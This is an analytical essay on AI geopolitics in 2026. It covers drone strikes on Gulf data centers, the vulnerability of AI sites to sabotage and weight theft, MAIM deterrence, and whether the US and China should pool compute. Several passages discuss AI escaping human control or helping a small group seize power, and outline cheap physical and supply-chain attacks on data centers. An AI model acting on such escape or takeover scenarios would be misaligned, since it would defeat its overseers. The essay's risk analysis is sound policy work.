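In early March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third data center in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon, quoted in the Associated Press report *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026), described structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Reuters, cited in Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center.

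Amazon warned at once that recovery would be slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain sites again later that month. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports the claim but no confirmation from Amazon. In September, Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain operation or one of its UAE sites. It was still working on two others, according to an AFP story in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

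Amazon had already spread its computing over several sites. It divides each region into at least three zones so that others can take over if one fails, but all the zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of one another. That protects customers from a fire or a power failure but not from a war. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its backup arrangements to withstand. In the formula above, sites that one attacker can reach in the same campaign count as closer to one site than to three.

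Most of the UAE customers recovered by moving to other regions, where Amazon had room for them. An AI project could similarly protect its models by keeping copies elsewhere, since a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up only about 2 terabytes. Replacing the chips would be harder, because a project that uses all its compute has no spare region to move to. It would keep its past progress but continue more slowly.

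The risk of attack depends as much on where the sites are as on how many there are. The American mainland is much harder for Iran to reach than Bahrain, and a Chinese attack on the mainland would risk nuclear war. Chips that American laboratories use in the Gulf, such as those planned for OpenAI at G42's campus in the UAE, are more exposed.

### Finding and guarding a gigawatt site

A site of this size is hard to hide for long. Epoch AI uses commercial satellite images to date each stage of construction and estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment. A government with its own satellites can presumably do better. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such sites are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. The UAE began considering underground data centers anyway after the strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's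 *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

The images show much less about how the chips are used. Epoch AI can estimate Ulanqab's compute but lists its user only as "possibly ByteDance". Satellite images would show a new campus like the one at Tianwan, but they probably wouldn't reveal an order putting twenty existing sites under one management.

Commercial data centers have guards and fences to keep out intruders, but these offer no protection against missiles and may not stop a capable saboteur. The most detailed public account of this vulnerability is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the American firm Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a large AI data center with former special forces operators in November 2024. They found strict protection against some threats and almost none against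 others. One of the former operators thought an attack costing less than $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year.

Those figures come from one visit and the judgment of a few people, and Harris and Harris redacted the details that would let others check them. They also report that simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack. A project with one very valuable site would have strong reason to make these additions, while a project that borrowed capacity from a dozen companies would have to persuade each company to make them, since Harris and Harris found no consistent security standard across the industry.

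### Disrupting the work

Sabotage of software, power or supplies can stop research while leaving the chips intact. Spreading a project over many sites gives less protection against this, because the sites often share the same weaknesses. Harris and Harris report that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could allow sabotage, and that one Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the world's supply of a small control chip used in servers. A fault in such a part could affect every site. Replacements are slow because many key components have waiting lists of several years, and China could quietly delay the ones it makes. Harris and Harris expect moving production to America or its allies to take years.

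Splitting a standard training run across several sites can make disruption worse, because every site has to wait for the others. If each of five sites is unavailable 2 percent of the time, the run stops about 10 percent of the time. Methods that let the remaining sites continue, like the one Google DeepMind tested, would cut the average loss of compute to 2 percent.

Separate companies use different software, managers and security teams, so an attacker who paralyzes one leaves the others working. A merged project that standardized these would lose some of that protection, and no single project could keep all of it. The advantage is smaller than one would expect from the number of companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent from some of the same cloud providers and all the American laboratories depend on a few chip suppliers.

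Precautions also disrupt work, as OpenAI found when it restricted the use of its Astra model in August 2026. If security rules slowed everyone by a fifth, a merger with 3.5 times the compute would produce a 1.5-fold speedup instead of 1.9-fold, assuming an α of 0.5.

### Stealing models and methods

The most valuable thing to steal is usually a model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief needs to run it. RAND proposed five security levels for protecting them in 2024, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

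1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The ordinary operations of leading state agencies.
5. The top-priority operations of the most capable state agencies.

Harris and Harris think a superintelligence project would need Level 5 security. This includes keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, disabling most communication in the hardware itself, inspecting devices routinely and formally verifying key components. A former Israeli intelligence operative told them this would be "really hard" to achieve.

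Preventing espionage would be harder still for a project with many sites. Each site that runs the model needs a copy of its weights, and sites that share a training run need fast links to each other. If each site had an independent 2 percent chance of a leak in a year, ten sites would have an 18 percent chance of at least one. So although dispersal makes a project less vulnerable to missiles, it increases the risk of espionage. The project could limit that risk by running its best model at a few well-guarded sites and using the others for small experiments and older models.

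The comparison with several rival companies is different, because each has its own model. If four companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 34 percent. Merging them into one project with equally good security would reduce that to 10 percent. This would greatly improve protection against criminals or small states that would be satisfied with any strong model. China would want the leader's model, and the chance of losing that model would stay at 10 percent. A theft from the merged project would also give China the best methods of all four companies.

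Forethought similarly finds the overall effect of centralizing on theft unclear. It expects a single project to have better security, with fewer systems to protect and more government help. But that project would attract stronger and earlier attacks, and it might have more staff and buildings than the companies it replaced. Governments could also give separate companies some of the same help. Forethought thinks centralizing is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China.

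Methods are harder to protect than model weights because a useful idea may fit on a page or in one employee's memory, and limits on network traffic can't stop it from leaking that way. Merging laboratories exposes more staff to each idea unless managers restrict what each person can see, which would reduce the benefit of merging.

### What stolen weights are worth without the compute

Stealing a model does not give the thief the chips that trained it. If OpenAI's chips can run 20 million AI researchers, as one estimate above suggests, a project with 2.6 times less compute could run about 7.7 million copies of the same model. It would also have less compute for the experiments those copies run.

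Suppose the two projects have equally good AI on the day the thief gets the stolen model working. The owner has r times the thief's compute, so the thief advances at r^(−α) times the owner's speed. After t months, the owner's new lead, in months of its own work, is

lead = t × (1 − r^(−α))

The table gives the lead after six months. The ratio of 2.6 is the estimate for OpenAI versus a pooled Chinese project at the end of 2026, and the ratio of 10 is the estimate for OpenAI versus ByteDance.

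| Owner's compute advantage | α of 0.3 | α of 0.5 | α of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | 1.5 months | 2.3 months | 3.2 months |
| 10 times | 3.0 months | 4.1 months | 5.0 months |

A single theft therefore eliminates the owner's accumulated lead, but not the advantage that produced it. Pooling its own country's chips also helps the thief, because it falls behind more slowly after the theft. The actual lead would probably be somewhat larger than the table shows if the thief had to adapt a model built for Nvidia's chips to run on Huawei's.

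Repeated theft is much more damaging than a single theft. At an α of 0.5, if the thief with 2.6 times less compute got a new copy every month, it would never be more than about two weeks behind, plus the time needed to install each copy. Harris and Harris fear something like this. They consider it almost certain that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American laboratory, and write that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the laboratories are secure.

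Compute would still matter after a model was stolen. A country with more chips could run more copies of the same model, in research and in the rest of its economy, and a project that only copies can't overtake its source. Harris and Harris describe a way around this limit, in which China steals what it needs from a laboratory close to superintelligence, secretly sabotages that laboratory, and has its own companies finish the work. From a country with less compute, theft and sabotage together are a more serious threat than either alone.

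### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would use these weaknesses to stop one another from seeking dominance through AI. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument, it has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop weapons far faster than its rivals, and perhaps neutralize their nuclear forces.
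2. The rivals could not rely on its promise not to do so.
3. Large AI projects are vulnerable, so rivals would threaten to sabotage one before it succeeded, starting with covert action and moving to physical attacks if necessary.
4. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the attempt.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Oscar Delaney object that states could not count on retaliation or on knowing who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither is necessary, because sabotage can work even if nobody learns who did it.

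Knowing when to act is a more difficult problem. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor signs of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 for this reason. A government might attack a harmless cloud expansion or miss a real breakthrough. Arnold adds that spies would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites. Merging the laboratories into one project would make them easier to watch.

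Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise the danger of attacking too early on bad intelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the same three writers, adds that there is no obvious threshold for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose using AI research that runs entirely without people as the threshold, but they also argue that a threat can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

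The analogy is not very reassuring, because a collapsed power grid is easy to see, while automation is gradual. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents already worked more hours than its staff but did little of the high-level planning. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the same laboratory had crossed the line.

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if the state continues, because the state would have to spend money and time on protection, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would cause delay, which is a weaker result than the one in the fourth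 step.

Another dispute is over how quickly automated research could produce superintelligence. The researcher David Abecassis argues that it could do so within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. The nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027* would leave a state time to carry out an attack it had already prepared, but little time to find out whether the attack was justified.

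The Gulf strikes are weak evidence for either side. Iran was already at war, and Amazon attributed the damage to that conflict, not to any attempt to stop an AI project. The strikes make it more believable that a state at war would hit commercial data centers, but they are little help in predicting whether China or America would start a war to do so.

Dividing a project's chips among more sites increases the number of strikes needed to slow it. At an α of 0.5, an attacker has to destroy three-quarters of a project's compute to halve its research speed. That takes one successful strike if all the chips are at one site, but 15 if they are divided equally among 20 sites, or 18 if α is 0.3. Fifteen strikes on another nuclear power's territory would look like the start of a general war, so a rival might hesitate much longer before attacking a dispersed project. If it did attack, the consequences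 would probably be far worse than those of a single strike.

Better security against spies and hackers creates the same difficulty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid security measures that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Harris and Harris recommend nearly the opposite, a new data center designed for security from the start. Their approach would better protect a government against theft, but leave a frightened rival with fewer options short of a military strike.

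## Whether pooling keeps its advantage after the rival responds

A country that fears its rival's pooled project can pool its own chips in response. Either country's gain from pooling therefore depends on what the other does.

### The four outcomes

In the earlier example, country A has 60 units of compute and country B has 12. Suppose A's largest project starts with 15 percent of A's units, and B's largest starts with 25 percent of B's. A country that pools puts all its chips into one project. The last column shows how many units the larger project could spare for other uses, such as safety research, and still match the smaller one.

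| Who pools | A's project | B's project | Project ratio | Units the leader can spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 3 | 3 | A: 6 |
| Only B | 9 | 12 | 0.75 | B: 3 |
| Only A | 60 | 3 | 20 | A: 57 |
| Both | 60 | 12 | 5 | A: 48 |

B does best if it pools and A does not, because its project then goes from having a third of the compute of A's project to having a third more. If both pool, A's project has five times the compute of B's, which matches the national ratio, and B is worse off than if neither had pooled. But if both countries care only about the ratio between their projects, each does better by pooling whatever the other does, so both would pool.

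Mutual pooling favors the country whose chips were more divided at the start, which isn't always the country with more chips. It multiplies the project ratio by b / a, which is B's original project share divided by A's. By the estimates for the end of 2026, OpenAI has about 14 percent of American compute and ByteDance perhaps 20 percent of the compute inside China, so full pooling by both countries would raise the project ratio from about 10 to 14. If OpenAI's share passed 20 percent in 2027, mutual pooling would start to favor China.

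Neither country is likely to pool everything. Merging only America's five largest laboratories would give its leading project about 3.5 times as much compute as it has now. China might pool three-quarters of the chips on its soil. On these assumptions, America's leading project would have about 2.6 times as much compute as China's if only China pooled, 35 times as much if only America did and 9 times as much if both did. If both pooled, their costly mergers would leave the ratio almost unchanged.

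### Would one Western project be faster?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the American side of this choice in Forethought's essay on a single Western project. They write that speeding up American AI could reduce racing, since a country with a bigger lead can slow down later and still stay ahead. Combining the laboratories' compute might provide that lead, but bureaucracy, less innovation and a Chinese response could each erase it.

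The first two losses would have to be large to cancel the gain from 3.5 times the compute. The merged project would have to lose 31 percent of its speed if α, the exponent that links compute to research speed, is 0.3, and 63 percent if α is 0.8. In an online discussion of the Forethought essay, one participant blamed decades of slow progress in fusion power on governments that put most of their money into one reactor design. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so the example doesn't settle how much centralizing slows research.

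A Chinese response could cancel the gain by itself, by reducing the ratio from 35 to 9. China might also try to slow America down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Forethought also expects that the leaders of a project the government had set up to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead.

### The case for a single project

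The best arguments for a single project are about safety. One critic of the Forethought essay compared building advanced AI to drawing balls from an urn that contains some dangerous ones. If each of five projects has an independent 5 percent chance of building an AI that escapes control, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will. The critic also argued that a safe AI built a few months earlier might not help much, because attacking humanity is easier than defending it.

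A single project could also investigate a warning sign without a domestic competitor overtaking it. Only one group of managers would have to agree to stop, and the government could enforce one set of safeguards instead of five. Rules strict enough to stop five companies from racing might amount to central control anyway. On this view, even slow bureaucracy helps by leaving more time for safety research, and a bigger lead adds to that time. In the example, A can spare 6 units if neither country pools and 48 if both do.

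Davidson replied that one careful laboratory might instead protect the others, by sharing a reliable way to control AI or by proving that standard training methods are dangerous. Davidson would rather have five projects of which two find a solution than one project with a two-in-five chance of finding it. The advantage of having several projects could disappear once AI can design weapons that threaten civilization. In a later comment, Davidson thought two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

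The urn argument depends on how many risky models people build, not how many projects there are. A single project in a hurry to beat China could build five in a row. Merging the laboratories therefore reduces the risk only if the merged project slows down.

A lead might make only the leader more cautious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either pause or race, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the countries are nearly level, both race unless they consider a catastrophe far worse than losing. With a wider gap, the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing to try to overtake it. In this model, pooling by B alone is especially dangerous because it makes the two projects nearly equal. Pooling by A could make A more careful and B more reckless.

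### The political cost

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing laboratories have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's wrongdoing, and they have to sell good models to keep up. A coup would be easier with a single project, which could keep its best models to itself and would probably work closely with the president. Fewer outside experts could also find out if someone secretly trained its models to serve a small group.

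Laws could limit the project, but a project with that much power might ignore them. Competition between companies is a limit that is harder to remove. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, adds that this much power could corrupt the people who hold it, even if they started with good intentions.

Hadshar and Davidson call their conclusion very uncertain, and it depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of disaster from AI that escapes human control below 10 percent. Someone who thinks it is much higher has less reason to worry about which people control the project. They also say they could be wrong if China lacked the chips to respond. The 2026 estimates suggest China would lack them, but they also weaken the case for centralizing to stay ahead of China, since OpenAI alone would have more compute than a pooled Chinese project.

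Davidson has suggested a compromise in which one project does the initial training and safety testing, and more than five companies adapt and sell the models. The project could not sell anything itself or lobby politicians. This would end the domestic race to train larger models while keeping competition for customers, but Davidson says the proposal needs more work to show that the limits are enforceable.

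Forethought disagrees with another argument for centralizing now, which is that it will happen anyway, so the government might as well do it carefully. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of projects, but argues that if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market has room for at least two.

### Does racing for a decisive lead defeat its own purpose?

A government might accept these political costs if it thought the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all others. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this belief is actually a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care most about survival, then a country that races faces three dangers:

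1. **War.** If rivals can steal the project's work, its lead disappears. If they can't, they have a reason to attack before it succeeds.
2. **Loss of control.** Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if AI improves extremely fast, which leaves little time to learn how to control it. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner.
3. **Tyranny.** Even if the project keeps control of the AI, the few people in charge could use it to take over their own country.

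Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a country should also hold back when

10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 11%

Even unreliable inspections might give that much confidence. But the scores are invented. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, the threshold would be 50 percent.

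Whether restraint is worth that much depends on how likely and how bad a loss of control would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, calculates that if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country would rather hold back together with its rival than race alone only when the chance of losing control is above 10 percent. Below that, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly find that cooperation becomes more stable when governments think the risks exceed the benefits of being first, but add that both countries might race even then.

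Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe can't stop a race that has already begun. In simplified form, let q be the chance of catastrophe, D its cost to each country, V the prize for finishing first and S the prize for finishing second. The expected results are

first: (1 − q)V − qD

second: (1 − q)S − qD

The difference is (1 − q)(V − S). The cost D cancels out, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't make finishing second more attractive.

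The cancellation works only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whichever country finishes first. If holding back persuades the rival to slow down too, q falls and D matters again. *Against racing to AGI* argues that restraint would do this, because a country is less likely to race if it doesn't fear its rival will win. It takes no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a race has already begun.

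In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to start. They doubt war is as likely as Katzke and Futerman suggest, because leaders who think of superintelligence as science fiction won't attack a nuclear power over its data centers. But they think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

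A country could pool its chips without racing, perhaps to improve safety. Its rival would see the larger project more easily than the reason for it, and might respond as if the country were racing.

An international project would avoid this problem if both countries joined. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively calls such a project feasible and desirable. But when discussing the earlier essay, its authors thought America and China were very unlikely to agree to work together.

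### Can a country wait and pool only if its rival does?

America could leave its chips divided and threaten to pool them if China pools first. The threat is believable if carrying it out is in America's interest. In the example, A improves its ratio from 0.75 to 5 by pooling in response to B. In reality, America might not need to respond, since OpenAI would still be ahead of a pooled Chinese project.

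Waiting is safest when the national ratio is high. Suppose α is 0.5, the projects start level and A takes six months to respond. B's 12-unit project would get less than a month ahead, and A's pooled project would catch up in about three weeks. If B had 30 units instead of 12, it would get five months ahead, and A would need another six and a half months to catch up, by which time a short takeoff could be over.

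A also has to notice that B has pooled its chips, which could take months if B left them where they were. Once A knew, contracts would help it respond, because its leading laboratory could rent more chips while the government was still preparing a merger.

A has a harder time convincing B that it won't pool first, because B knows that A's ratio would rise from 3 to 20 if A pooled and B did not. Katzke and Futerman think no realistic promise can outweigh the incentives when a country's survival is at stake, so they would rely on inspections. The legal obstacles to a national project make American restraint more believable, but they would also slow an American response. Advance agreements to lend chips would speed up that response, though China might see them as the start of pooling.

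China can make the same threat. If it responded to American pooling by pooling three-quarters of its own chips, the ratio would be about 9, slightly below today's 10. If American leaders expected this, they would have little reason to pool for a compute advantage, which would last only until China pooled too. If they thought China would respond too late, the threat wouldn't deter them, and China might turn to sabotage instead. In the simplest model of the American-Chinese race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), both countries end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated.

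A country that waits can also reduce the harm it would suffer if its rival got ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that America make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. Such defenses would make matching every increase in the rival's compute less urgent.
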